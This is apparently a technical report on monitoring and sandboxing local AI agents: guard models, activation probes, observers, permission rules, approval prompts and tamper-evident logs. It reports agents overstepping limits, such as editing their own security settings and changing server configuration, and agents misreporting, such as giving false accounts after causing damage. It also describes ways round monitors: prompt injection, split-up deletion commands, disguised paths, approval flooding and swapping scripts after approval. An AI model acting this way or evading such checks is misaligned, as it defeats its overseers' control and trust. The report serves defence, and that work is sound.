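The guards also err in opposite directions. AgentDoG correctly judged 98.8% of unsafe actions but only 26.5% of safe ones, so it would constantly interrupt a long task. TS-Guard correctly judged 74.7% of unsafe actions and 94.4% of safe ones, but wrongly flagging 5.6% of safe actions still makes a false alarm very likely over 50 steps. Ordinary office work should cause fewer alarms, because benchmarks contain many deliberately confusing cases.

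Some guards can ask a question instead of blocking. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained guards with 4 and 8 billion parameters to choose between letting the agent continue, asking a question and stopping the agent. They marked three points in each harmful run: the first step at which the risk is visible, the step that breaks the rule, and the last step at which intervening still prevents the harm. During training, the reward is highest for letting the agent continue before the first point, asking between the first and second, and stopping the agent at the third. For harmless steps, the guard also learns from rules that explain its own earlier false alarms.

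The 4-billion version scored 53.0 on Youden's J, the share of harmful cases caught minus the share of harmless cases wrongly flagged. The best competing open guard scored 46.2. A guard that caught 80% of harmful cases and wrongly flagged 27% of harmless ones would also score 53, so the best open guards are still far from the 1% in the example above.

### Small classifiers for incoming text

A monitor that only has to recognise planted instructions can be much smaller. *AgentRedBench* (2026) presents AgentRedGuard, which runs on an ordinary processor and scans what a tool returns before the agent reads it. A version with 23 million parameters took 9.5 milliseconds to scan a tool's response, and the main version took about four times as long. AgentRedGuard cut the success rate of attacks by 75 to 77 percentage points across agents from three model families.

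It also raised no false alarms on 110 harmless responses, but with so small a sample, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate extends to 2.7%. At that rate, a task that reads 50 documents would have about a 75% chance of at least one false alarm. An owner should therefore test the classifier on a few hundred of the firm's documents before letting it block anything.

Other small classifiers check what the user asks for. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents versions with 22 to 304 million parameters that also highlight the words behind each verdict. The largest version scored 87.7 on WildGuardMix, a set of safe and unsafe prompts, while a guard with 7 billion parameters scored 88.9. The 304-million-parameter version's score fell to 79.0 when it was trained on prompts from a different collection. Such a classifier could screen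 the requests that office staff type into a shared agent, but it would not stop the agent from following an instruction hidden in an invoice, because it doesn't check the agent's actions.

### MobileGrail, a guard that runs on a phone

Guards for agents that tap and type on a screen have a harder job, because the same tap can be what the user wanted or a theft. *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter guard that first screens the user's instruction, then predicts in words what each proposed action will do and judges the prediction. The guard made phone agents safer overall. But in one of its training examples, a user asks the agent to buy a white T-shirt on Amazon, and the tap on the checkout button is labeled unsafe. A guard that learns from such labels will tend to interrupt purchases that the user asked for.

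*MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, November 2026) describes a guard small enough to run on the phone, so no screenshot of a bank account or private message has to leave the device. Before each action, the guard receives the user's request, the current screen, the proposed action and up to three earlier steps, but not the agent's reasoning.

Three steps of history are often too few, so the guard also keeps a *task state*, a short record that it rewrites at every step. One part lists what the user has authorised, including details the agent looked up on the user's behalf. Another lists instructions that came from the screen and actions that conflict with the authorisation. A third lists completed operations, so the guard can detect if the agent is about to repeat a payment.

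Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a money transfer. At step 2, the agent finds the recipient's number in WhatsApp, and the guard adds it to the authorised details. At step 6, the agent selects a different recipient. The WhatsApp screen is no longer in the recent history, but the number is still in the task state, so the guard can detect the conflict. The agent presses "Send" at step 8 and "Confirm" at step 9, when the money moves.

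The guard gives two separate labels. *Unsafe* applies only to the action that commits the violation, here "Confirm". *Block* may apply to any step from the choice of recipient, which is the first step the user's request can't explain, through "Confirm". The guard must block an unsafe action, but it can also block earlier steps without learning that choosing a recipient is dangerous in itself.

To get reliable labels, Zhang and colleagues built an environment of 32 apps that record the effect of every action, so they could identify the committing step, the one that moved the money or shared the file. A large hosted model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, wrote worked examples for the small models to imitate. A second round of training used rewards that penalized missing the committing step twice as heavily as blocking too early. The guard could block at any point within the permitted window.

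They tested the guard on MobileVeto, a set of 210 harmful runs, each paired with a harmless run that performs the same operation with permission. Most of the runs use apps absent from the guard's training data. The best version, built on the 2-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-2B, intercepted 76.2% of violations, compared with 64.5% for the same model with only written instructions. Premature interventions fell from 58.6% to 5.2%. Gemini intercepted 95.5% of violations but intervened too early in 13.4% of cases, and using it requires sending every screen to Google.

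The guard still blocked 15.7% of the harmless tasks at least once. Runs in the training data averaged just under 10 steps. If the test runs were about as long, the false-alarm rate was a little under 2% per step. At that rate, a 50-step task would more likely than not be interrupted unnecessarily.

The task state accounts for much of the improvement. In a separate comparison, Zhang and colleagues removed the record of what was and wasn't authorised. Interceptions fell from 82.8% to 73.1%, and the share of harmless tasks blocked rose from 20.5% to 31.9%. They also tested 35 pairs of identical actions, one authorised and one not. The full guard judged both actions correctly in 22 pairs, while the version without the record did so in only 7. An invoice agent's guard could likewise keep a note that the owner authorised only moving files within one folder.

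With the guard in place, a phone agent running on Qwen3.8-27B suffered 3 fully successful attacks in 110 tasks instead of 13, and completed 58 tasks instead of 48. It completed more because, when blocked, it gets a message explaining what it must not do and continues the task. Partly successful attacks rose from 12 to 18, since an attack that the guard interrupts partway counts as partial.

The version tested on a phone with a Snapdragon 8 Elite chip was a different one, quantized to 4 bits, with shorter reasoning and without the second round of training. Its median delay was 4.7 seconds per check, slightly less than the 5.1 seconds for the hosted Gemini. It intercepted 71.4% of violations, with 6.6% premature interventions. It used 3.67 GiB of memory, although the formula gives only 1 GB for its weights, so it is worth measuring memory use on the actual device. A 4.7-second delay is tolerable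 for a handful of payments, but checking all 600 calls in the invoice job would take 47 minutes.

### Activation probes

If a machine has no memory left for a second model, its owner can monitor the agent with an activation probe, which reads the internal numbers, called activations, that the agent's own model computes as it runs. Each layer of Qwen3.8-27B computes a list of 5,120 activations for every token. The probe multiplies each activation in a list by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1. At 2 bytes per weight, the probe takes about 10 kilobytes of memory, and it adds negligible delay because the model has already computed the activations.

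Building one takes four steps:

1. **Collect.** Run the agent on ordinary tasks and on staged attacks, and save the activations just before each tool call.
2. **Label.** Mark each saved step as harmful or harmless.
3. **Fit.** Use logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find the weights that best separate the two groups. Try several layers and keep the one that does best on examples left out of the fitting.
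4. **Set the threshold.** Run the probe on fresh, harmless steps and choose a score that only a tolerable share of them exceed, such as one in 1,000.

In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) followed much the same procedure with a model that looks for security flaws in code. They fed 200 of its analyses back through the model, averaged the activations over the first 256 tokens of reasoning, and fitted probes to detect whether an analysis contained particular steps, such as tracing where data goes. The probes had AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.98, where guessing would give 0.5. AUROC is the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one.

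Classifiers that read only the text did about as well as the probe. A probe is worth using only if it detects something that the text doesn't show, so an owner should first run a small text classifier on the same examples. Probes can also be harder to set up, because many local server programs return only text, and the owner may have to run the agent through a programming library such as Transformers to get the activations.

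A probe also detects only what it learned from its training examples. If the staged attacks in those examples all involve stolen passwords, the probe may miss an instruction to delete backups.

### Adapters that share the agent's model

*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents ReDiR, a method that reuses the agent's model to steer its next action. It targets requests split into harmless-looking pieces. In the paper's example, a user asks for a function that returns "rm -rf", a command that deletes files, then for a function that returns "/", the top folder of the whole disk, and finally asks the agent to run the two together. A guard that checks only the last request finds nothing obviously wrong.

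Before each action, ReDiR switches on an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, and the model rereads the whole history. The adapter condenses it into eight lists of numbers. ReDiR then switches the adapter off and adds the lists to the model's normal input. If the history is harmful as a whole, these numbers make the model more likely to end the task.

Dai and colleagues showed the same model the harmful goal stated openly, collected its refusals, and trained the adapter to produce the same refusals when the goal was spread over several turns. They used only 55 tasks involving files. In tests of 365 split-up attacks, the success rate fell from 62.2% to 5.5% for Qwen3.5-9B, and from 48.2% to zero for a model from Mistral. The method worked almost as well on databases, shops and other tools not used in training, and it caused no unnecessary refusals in 50 harmless tasks.

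ReDiR used between 1.3 and 3.3 MiB of extra memory. MAGE, a competing method that needs a separate 4-billion-parameter model, used 8,417 MiB, in line with the formula for 16-bit weights. ReDiR made each action 16 to 24% slower because the model has to read the history twice.

ReDiR was much less effective against prompt injection. On AgentDojo, it reduced the attack success rate on Qwen3.5-9B only from 20.7% to 13.1%. MAGE reduced it to 1.2% but also prevented many legitimate tasks. ReDiR is therefore better suited to an employer worried about staff misusing an office agent than to a firm worried about invoices containing hidden instructions. Training took about 38 hours on a graphics processor, which is practical for an organisation but a lot to ask of a home user.

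### Observers trained on the same weights

A model can also answer questions about its own conduct, though it needs training to do this well. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds a new role, the *observer*, to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer uses the same weights as the assistant and answers questions about it in the third person, such as whether the assistant ran the code it claims to have run. Its answers don't go into the assistant's context, so they can't influence what the assistant does next.

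The training rewards only accuracy. In one exercise, the observer predicts what the assistant will do, and the trainers check the prediction against several actual responses. In another, the assistant receives a secret instruction, such as "talk like a pirate", and the observer has to work out the instruction from the response.

The observer had an average AUROC of 0.907 across five tests of flattery, lying, cheating on coding tasks and similar behaviour. A separate, more capable model that read the same transcripts scored 0.828, and asking the assistant itself scored 0.776. Sharing the weights seems to matter, because two larger models trained on the same questions scored 0.684 and 0.647.

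An observer appeals to a local owner because it gives a second opinion without requiring a second model. The tests covered only one model, with its written reasoning turned off, and the coding test had 40 cases. None of the tests involved a hijacked agent. An observer seems most useful after a job, for example to check whether the agent opened all 300 invoices before it reported which ones were unpaid.

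### Reading the written reasoning

Many agent models write out their reasoning before they act. A local owner can read all of it, whereas a hosting company may supply only a summary. Searching the reasoning for phrases such as "ignore the user" takes almost no computation, and a guard model can check the reasoning along with the tool call. Qwen3.8-27B writes its reasoning by default, but users can switch this off to save time, which leaves the monitor with no reasoning to check.

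A monitor that can read the reasoning may still fail to use it. In Li and colleagues' study of security analyses, a jury of three OpenAI models classified each analysis as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury received the code, the reasoning, the final answer and even the correct answer. On one model's analyses, it was right 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. Across the analyses from three models, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect ones as incorrect.

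In one case, the jury of models unanimously accepted a confident explanation of a flaw that didn't exist, while a human expert given the same material rejected it. Fluent reasoning can mislead a monitor, and guards small enough to run alongside an agent are probably easier to mislead than the models on this jury. The agent's reasoning may also leave out what drove its action. A suspicious sentence in that reasoning is a sensible reason to stop the agent, but a reassuring one shouldn't override an alarm about the action itself.

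### After the model changes

Any monitor that uses the agent's activations depends on the exact version of the model. If the owner quantizes the agent, fine-tunes it on company documents or installs a new release, the activations change. A threshold that flagged one harmless step in 1,000 may then flag many more or miss real attacks.

How much this matters will vary. The observer's score fell only from 0.907 to 0.899 when it judged an assistant slightly altered by training. ReDiR was more sensitive. In a small test where the adapter ran on a 4-billion-parameter model and the agent on a related 9-billion-parameter model, successful attacks rose from zero to 16.7%. Quantization produces a much smaller mismatch, so the test shows the direction of the problem more than its likely size.

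The owner can fix this by keeping the labelled examples originally used to fit the probe. After any change, the owner can run them through the new version, reset the threshold, and refit the probe if it no longer separates the two groups well. An adapter or observer needs retesting and perhaps retraining.

A guard that reads only text doesn't need refitting when the agent changes, although quantizing the guard itself makes it less effective. The loss was small for MobileGrail, whose interception rate fell by at most 1.4 percentage points, but in the version with longer reasoning, the share of violations that got through rose from 19.0% to 22.1%.

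### Which actions to check, and where

It makes sense to have a model check an action before the agent takes it only if the action is hard to undo or affects someone outside the machine. Fixed permission rules can handle most other actions.

| What the agent does | Monitor | When |
|---|---|---|
| Reads or moves files within the task's folder | Fixed rule and a log | No model check beforehand |
| Takes in a document, email or web page | Small text classifier on the ordinary processor | Before the agent reads it |
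| Deletes files, sends messages, runs commands or changes settings | Guard model of 2 to 4 billion parameters at 4 bits | Before the action |
| Makes a payment, or does something the guard flags | A person | Before the action |
| Completes a long job | Observer or larger guard | After the event |

Suppose the invoice agent also sends 20 payment reminders. If the guard checks only those, at two seconds each, it adds 40 seconds to the job instead of 20 minutes. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one unnecessary interruption drops from near certainty to about 18%. The guard will miss any harmful action on the unchecked list, so that list should contain only actions the owner can reverse.

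Test results support putting system commands and deletions on the list of actions the monitor checks. In *RAIL Guard* (2026), agents acted unsafely most often in system administration and work with files and databases, at a rate of 21.5% without a guard. The same tests show why the monitor must check the agent's actions as well as its messages. GPT-5.3 produced less unsafe text than GPT-5.2 but carried out unsafe tool calls about twice as often (16.8% against 8.0%).

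Probes and adapters can run at every step because they need so little compute. A probe works best as a trigger for the guard model. If the probe's score is high, the harness can call the guard model to check an action that would otherwise go unchecked. This also helps catch harmful tasks that someone has split into innocent-looking steps, which a list of risky actions can miss.

A second device is worth using when the guard doesn't fit on the same machine as the agent, or when the agent needs administrator rights and could switch off a monitor running there. A tool call is a few kilobytes of text, so sending it across an office network takes very little time. An old laptop can run a small guard, and at MobileGrail's speed a phone could check the 20 reminders in about a minute and a half. If the second device doesn't respond, the harness must refuse to act, or an attacker could bypass the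 check by breaking the connection. If the agent could alter the harness, the second device has to control the outgoing connection.

Checks run after the agent has finished are suited to actions that the owner can still reverse. Once the invoices are sorted, the owner can close the agent and use the whole 24 GB for a larger guard, which can go through all 600 calls overnight. If the guard finds that the agent misfiled a batch, the owner can use the log to move each file back to where it came from. If the agent has emailed bank details to a stranger, the owner can't get them back, but the overnight check may give the firm time to warn its bank.

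## Restricting and recording what the agent does

A firm can stop its agent from emailing bank details to a stranger even if it has no guard model. If the agent's tools can't connect to an unknown mail server, the email fails whether or not the model follows the planted instruction. Such controls take almost no memory and typically add milliseconds to a tool call, while a small guard model can add several seconds. But they only check an action against a list, so the owner has to work out in advance what belongs on it.

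### Where a tool call can be stopped

Suppose a planted instruction leads the invoice agent to propose a shell command, a line of text that starts other programs on the computer. This one would upload the file `bank.csv` to an unknown website. It has to get past five checks:

1. The harness compares the call with its rules. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends applying the rules that forbid actions first, then the rules that allow them. A rule against shell commands would end the matter here.
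2. If no rule settles the question, the harness shows the call to a person and waits for an answer.
3. The harness runs the command inside a container or a virtual machine. A container gives programs a restricted view of the files and the network, but they still share the computer's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which makes escape harder but takes more memory. If `bank.csv` isn't visible inside, the command can't find it.
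4. The command asks the kernel to open the file, and the kernel checks whether the agent's account has that right.
5. The command asks for a connection to the website, and a network filter compares the address with a list of permitted ones.

The model can stay outside the container because it only produces text. The owner needs to isolate the tools but can let the model server use the graphics card directly.

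The first check is the easiest to set up and to get around. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 77 of them, a rule covered the harness's file tools but not the shell, so an agent that couldn't open a file with the harness's reading tool could still print it with `cat`. Another 52 involved filters that search commands for forbidden words. A filter that blocks `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, doesn't block a line of Python that deletes the same file. Because the reports are public complaints, they illustrate how these failures happen but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

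The kernel checks whether the account is allowed to access the file, regardless of which command made the request. A *sandbox* is an environment that applies such limits to a program. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) adds that a sandbox works only if every relevant effect has to pass through it.

### Rules the agent can't change

Many owners start by restricting the agent with an instruction in its prompt, such as "ask before deleting anything". In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) gave an instruction of this kind to Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, then had each model decide five times whether to allow each of 150 proposed actions. Together, the models allowed 78.1% of the openly dangerous actions. The five decisions on the same action agreed only 48.7 to 71.3% of the time, even at the setting meant to make answers repeatable.

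The 78.1% figure makes prompts look somewhat less effective than they are, because Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, assuming nobody was there to refuse. GPT-6 Astra never refused outright, but it asked for confirmation in about a third of its answers, and a careful person would have turned some of those requests down. Prompts can also fail in a way that a careful user can't prevent. In 28 of Zhong and colleagues' reports, the instruction dropped out of the model's context when the harness shortened a long session.

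Jing also tested controls outside the model, using 117 commands that disguise a dangerous action, for example by spelling a protected path in an unusual way.

| Protection | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 0% |
| Rules that match the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| Fuller rule system with approvals and a log | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, plus an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

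The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. Jing then ran 94 attacks against the real sandbox, and 66 gave a usable result. Five of those took effect, which is nearly the same rate, but the simulation and the real sandbox often gave different results for the same attack. One of the five deleted a file on a different drive without reporting an error. The sandbox blocked writing everywhere outside the working folder, but blocked deletion only on the drive that held the folder. One author ran all these tests on one Windows computer, so the order of the rows is more reliable than the percentages.

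The tasks were refused because the rule system allowed the agent to use the computer's temporary folder but the sandbox didn't. An owner can avoid most such refusals by generating both sets of limits from a single list.

A rule in a settings file is better than one in the prompt, as long as the agent can't edit the file. Zhong and colleagues found reports of agents that changed an editor's security settings because those settings were in the project folder. In OpenClaw, one of the harnesses Meta suggests for Muse Glimmer, the tool for reading the configuration can't write to it. But OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* describes another tool that lets an agent request lasting changes to the configuration. In the default permission mode, OpenClaw makes permitted changes without asking anyone.

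*Microsoft Execution Containers*, an October 2026 announcement, states, "An agent cannot be its own security authority." Its example is a coding agent that is allowed to read a live server's configuration to understand it. The agent may decide that changing the configuration is the quickest way to finish the job, which is reasonable given the task but exceeds what the developer meant to allow. As with monitors, the rules should be kept under a different account from the agent's tools, so that the kernel refuses the edit whatever text the model produces.

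### A policy for one folder in, one folder out and two addresses

Take an invoice agent that may read the folder `inbox`, write to the folder `sorted`, and contact an exchange-rate service and one supplier's website. The owner could set this up in four steps:

1. Create an account without administrator rights for the agent's tools. Let it read `inbox` and write to `sorted`. Keep the harness, its settings and its log under a different account.
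2. Run the tools in a container that shows only these two folders, with `inbox` read-only, and leave all passwords out of it.
3. Give the container no direct network connection. Its only way out is a proxy, a small program that passes on web requests. The proxy runs under another account and accepts only the two addresses. It also looks up where those addresses lead, so the tools can't smuggle data out in look-up requests.
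4. In the harness, allow tools that list, read and copy files and make web requests. Forbid the shell. Require a person's approval before anything goes to the supplier's website.

| Proposed call | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Read `inbox/117.pdf` | Runs |
| Copy it to `sorted/Acme` | Runs |
| Delete `inbox/117.pdf` | Fails, because `inbox` is read-only |
| Read `inbox/latest`, a link that leads to the payroll folder | The harness refuses, and the container doesn't show the payroll folder anyway |
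| Upload a file to an unknown website | The proxy refuses |
| Send bank details to the supplier's website | A person decides |
| Put bank details in a request to the exchange-rate service | Runs |

The agent can now copy invoices but not move them, so the owner has to empty `inbox` after checking the result. This is a small nuisance, but it protects the originals.

Many home-made checks wrongly allow the link to the payroll folder because its name, `inbox/latest`, begins with the permitted folder. Teaching slides from UT Austin give the fix, which is to find out where the link leads and then compare that location with the permitted folder.

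The last row shows a weakness of allow-lists, which check where a request goes but not what it contains. The damage in this case is probably small, because the attacker doesn't control the exchange-rate service. It would be serious if the list included a webmail or file-sharing site, where anyone can open an account and collect what arrives. The owner can reduce the risk by having the proxy accept only one fixed form of request, in which only the currency and the date can vary.

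### What current software does by default

Few harnesses come close to this policy without extra work. Zhong and colleagues compared the default settings of six harnesses. People mostly use these harnesses with hosted models, but the protections act on the user's own computer and don't depend on where the model runs.

| Harness | File tools inside the project | File tools outside the project | Sandbox for shell commands |
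|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ask before writing | Ask | Optional |
| Codex CLI | Allow | Ask before reading, refuse writing | On, but offers to rerun failed commands outside it |
| OpenCode | Allow | Ask | None |
| Gemini CLI | Ask before writing | Refuse | Optional |
| Cursor | Allow | Allow | On, but offers to rerun failed commands outside it |
| VS Code Copilot | Ask before writing | Refuse | Optional |

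OpenClaw starts with fewer restrictions than most of these. According to OpenClaw, its sandbox is off by default and commands run on the host computer without prompts, because the software assumes a single trusted operator. Once the owner turns the sandbox on, the standard container has no network access, a read-only system folder and no administrator rights, which is a good base for the invoice policy. NemoClaw, Nvidia's security layer for OpenClaw, puts the whole agent in a sandbox. Nvidia's *What Is the Best Way to Add Privacy and Security Controls* says NemoClaw limits writing to two folders, blocks unlisted network addresses and lets the operator approve exceptions.

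OpenAI's *Sandbox* page explains that Codex relies on the operating system for sandboxing. Macs have this built in. Linux users should first install a small program called Bubblewrap, and Codex shows a warning at startup if it can't find the program. By default, the agent can edit files only in the working folder but can read more widely, so an owner has to add rules to stop it from reading particular files.

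Windows is catching up. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a preview that gives each agent its own account. In December 2025 it was off by default, and only an administrator could switch it on. The user can allow access always, never or on request to six personal folders, including Documents, Desktop and Downloads, but the choice applies to all six at once, which is far too coarse for the invoice agent. Execution Containers allow finer limits, because a developer lists the files and network addresses an agent may use and Windows enforces the list. They entered preview in June 2026, according to Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), and became generally available in October. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, reported that central controls for company administrators would follow "soon". A home user benefits from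 Execution Containers only if the harness's developer has adopted them.

Strict defaults can stop an agent from completing many tasks. Zhong and colleagues gave four harnesses 112 simple file tasks, some of which needed files outside the project. Codex completed all of them and interrupted the user 0.4 times per task on average. Claude Code completed 98% with 0.9 interruptions, Copilot's command-line version 96% with 1.3, and Gemini CLI 75% with 2.2. Gemini CLI's rule against leaving the project folder caused most of its failures. The tests used "don't ask again" wherever it was available, so people who approve each action separately would see more prompts.

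### Approval fatigue

A person who has to approve every action soon stops reading the prompts. Zhong and colleagues counted 80 reports in which the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when short of time. A long record of approvals is therefore poor evidence that anyone checked the actions.

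Attackers can exploit this by asking repeatedly. If a person wrongly approves 5% of harmful requests, an attacker who sends 20 gets at least one approved about 64% of the time, by the same arithmetic as for false alarms. A lockout after three refusals cuts this to 14%. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested such flooding on simulated approvers. It always worked without limits on repeated requests, and still worked 45 to 60% of the time with them. Because the approvers were programs with assumed error rates, the results are better evidence of the value of limits than of how often real people give in.

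Approval prompts also tend to show a command without explaining what it will do. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, Codex produced commands of up to 330 characters, and few people can tell at a glance what such a command does to their files. A short command like "Run setup.py" looks routine, but approving it approves whatever is in that file. The option to stop asking can be worse, because a user who accepts it for one small edit may allow every future edit made with the same program.

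Even an informed approval has to apply to exactly what runs. In an early version of Jing's system, an agent could get a script approved and then alter it before it ran. Two of seven such attacks deleted a test file. Jing changed the system to compare the script with the approved version, byte for byte, immediately before running it. After that, none of the seven attacks ran. Each approval should also work only once, and a request that nobody answers should count as refused.

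The best-supported way to reduce fatigue is to let the agent work freely inside a sandbox and ask only when it needs to leave. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that this reduced prompts in Claude Code by 84%. The approach depends on setting the sandbox's limits correctly. Some checks should also remain inside the sandbox. According to Anthropic, Claude Code still asks before a sandboxed command deletes the home directory or other critical folders.

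The common alternative is to have a model approve actions in the user's place. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often offer no other way to avoid constant prompts, and that users may have little control over the reviewing model. These reviewers also make mistakes. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems let through some actions that went beyond ambiguous requests.

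Zhong and colleagues' YoloFS is a layer for Linux that holds every file change in a separate store until the user accepts or discards the whole batch. After each command, the agent gets a list of the files that changed and can undo the command, but it can't accept its own changes. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks for the user's permission before the agent opens a sensitive file. The request names the file instead of the command.

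YoloFS was tested with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of them. With YoloFS, it detected and undid the damage in 8, and in the other 3 the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 simple tasks, YoloFS reduced Claude Code's interruptions from 0.9 to 0.4 per task with no loss of completed work, and reading and writing files stayed within about 2% of normal speed. The tests used a hosted Claude model, and a small local model might detect less of the damage. But the user can still discard the changes, which is a more important protection for a local agent than the model's own detection.

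Fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones cover the actions that matter. In the invoice policy, the one remaining prompt is for sending data to the supplier.

### What to record

Restrictions will sometimes be wrong, and then the owner needs to know what happened. An ordinary system log is a poor guide on its own. *Introducing Beacon*, a post by justindsouza promoting a logging tool, gives the example of a user who asks a coding agent to update one test. The system log shows that the agent changed the test, read a file of secrets, edited the settings of a live service and ran a deployment command, but it doesn't connect these actions to the request. A log that includes the request and the approvals shows that the user asked only for a changed test and that nobody approved the deployment.

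A useful log entry for the invoice agent would contain:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Sequence number and time | 412, 09:14:07 |
| New text the model received | The owner's instruction, or the text of invoice 117 |
| Tool call | Copy `inbox/117.pdf` to `sorted/Acme` |
| Result | Success, or the error message |
| Rule or approval | The rule that allowed the call, or who approved it and what they saw |
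| Identifiers | Hash of the model file, harness version, settings in force |

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. Recording the model file's hash would reveal a swapped chat template, the method used in three of the malicious files on Hugging Face.

Text logs are small if the harness stores each piece of text once. If each of the invoice job's 600 rounds adds 1,000 tokens, or about 4 kilobytes, the log takes 2.4 megabytes. Storing the whole prompt every round would take about 77 megabytes with a 32,768-token context.

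Privacy is the larger problem with logging. The log holds a second copy of every invoice the agent reads, including bank details and prices. In an office, it also records how each employee works. The owner should encrypt the log, limit who can read it and delete the text after a fixed period, unless a law requires the firm to keep it longer.

### Tracing below the harness

The harness can log only what passes through it. If a tool call starts a script, the log shows the script's name but not the files the script opens, which may number in the hundreds. Linux's audit system records such events in the kernel, and Microsoft's free tool Sysmon does a similar job on Windows.

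These traces grow quickly on a busy computer, and most of the events have nothing to do with the agent. If the agent runs under a separate account, the owner can limit recording to that account. Windows can also tag the processes an agent starts, according to Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, which helps when the agent runs in the user's own session. The YoloFS journal, written by the kernel, is a narrower alternative that lists every changed file and every access that the user had to decide on or a rule refused. It omits reads that the rules already allow, so it wouldn't show which invoices the agent opened.

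### A hash chain with four entries

Someone who alters an ordinary log leaves no trace in it. A hash chain fixes this by making each entry's hash depend on everything before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any text into a 256-bit number. The same text always gives the same number, and nobody has published a practical way to find two different texts that give the same number. The chain starts from a fixed value, h(0).

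Suppose a hijacked agent has sent an email to a stranger, and someone changes entry 2 to hide the recipient:

| i | Original entry | Original hash | Entry after the change | Hash that now fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened invoice 117 | h(1) = H(h(0), entry 1) | Same | h(1) |
| 2 | Sent email to a stranger | h(2) = H(h(1), entry 2) | Sent email to the accountant | h′(2) |
| 3 | Copied invoice 117 | h(3) = H(h(2), entry 3) | Same | h′(3) |
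| 4 | Reported the job finished | h(4) = H(h(3), entry 4) | Same | h′(4) |

If the forger changes only the text, anyone who recalculates the chain gets h′(2) where the log has h(2) and can see the alteration. If the forger also replaces h(2) with h′(2), the mismatch moves to entry 3, because h(3) was calculated from the old value. Replacing h(3) moves it to entry 4. Entry 4 is the last, so replacing h(4) as well makes the chain consistent again.

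The repair takes three hash calculations, which take far less than a second, and repairing a log with thousands of entries is hardly more difficult. A chain stored on the same machine can therefore reveal accidental damage and clumsy editing, but not tampering by someone who controls the machine and knows how the log works.

The forgery fails if somebody else holds a copy of h(4), because the rebuilt chain ends in h′(4) and the forger would need a false history that ends in the same 256-bit number. The copy should also include the sequence number. Deleting the last two entries leaves a valid chain that ends at h(2), and a checker can detect the deletion only by knowing that there were once four entries.

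### Keeping the latest hash without a network

A hash and its sequence number take up fewer than 100 characters, so an offline machine can hand them over in simple ways:

1. After every 100 entries, and at the end of each job, the logging program produces the latest number and hash.
2. It writes them to a recordable disc that can't be erased, or sends them over a cable to a second computer that accepts new hashes but has no command for deleting old ones. It could also display them as a square barcode for someone to photograph with a phone.
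3. To check the log, an auditor recalculates the chain and compares it with each stored hash.

Whoever controls the machine can still rewrite any entries made since the last copy, up to 99 of them here, so the interval should be shorter for riskier work. The owner can keep the disc in a drawer if the worry is a hijacked agent. But if the owner might forge entries, a client or auditor has to hold the disc, because the owner could throw it away and burn another with the new hashes.

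A stored hash shows that the log hasn't changed since the hash was stored, but not that the entries were true when the program wrote them or that the program recorded everything. To show an outsider which software was running, the user needs attestation, a signed statement from the hardware.

Deleting old text for privacy would normally break the chain. The logger can avoid this by keeping each text in a separate file with a long random number and putting only the hash of the two in the chain. The owner can then delete the text and the random number and still verify the chain. Without the random number, somebody could work out short contents, such as an account number, from the hash by trying every possibility.

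### Signs that a control has failed

A gap in the sequence numbers, such as 411 followed by 413, means an entry is missing, though not necessarily that someone removed it. When two programs wrote to Jing's log at the same time, 9.66% of the records disappeared, and with eight programs 31.32% did. Jing stopped the losses by making each program wait its turn, which made every write about 4.5 times slower. Jing's reader program also skipped damaged lines without a warning, so a checker should count damaged lines separately. The harness has to number each call before running it, because if the logger numbers entries only as it saves them, a lost entry leaves no gap. A logger that has stopped altogether leaves no gap either, but if it normally records a routine entry every minute, the absence of those entries shows that it has stopped.

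The system trace may contain actions that can't be traced to anything in the harness log. One tool call can cause thousands of system events, so matching them one by one is impractical. A simpler test is whether every program that ran under the agent's account descends from a recorded tool call. A program that doesn't may be left over from an earlier job, or it may be a second harness or malware. It is also worth checking whether the agent reported work that left no trace on the disk. In 68% of Zhong and colleagues' harmful cases where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it gave a false account of what had happened.

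Updates can loosen rules without changing the settings file or its hash. For example, OpenClaw agents can now send messages from one chat service to another by default, and an upgrade applies this default wherever the owner hasn't set the option. The owner should therefore write out important restrictions in full, even when they match the current default, and log the rules actually in force. The OpenClaw command `openclaw sandbox explain` prints them.

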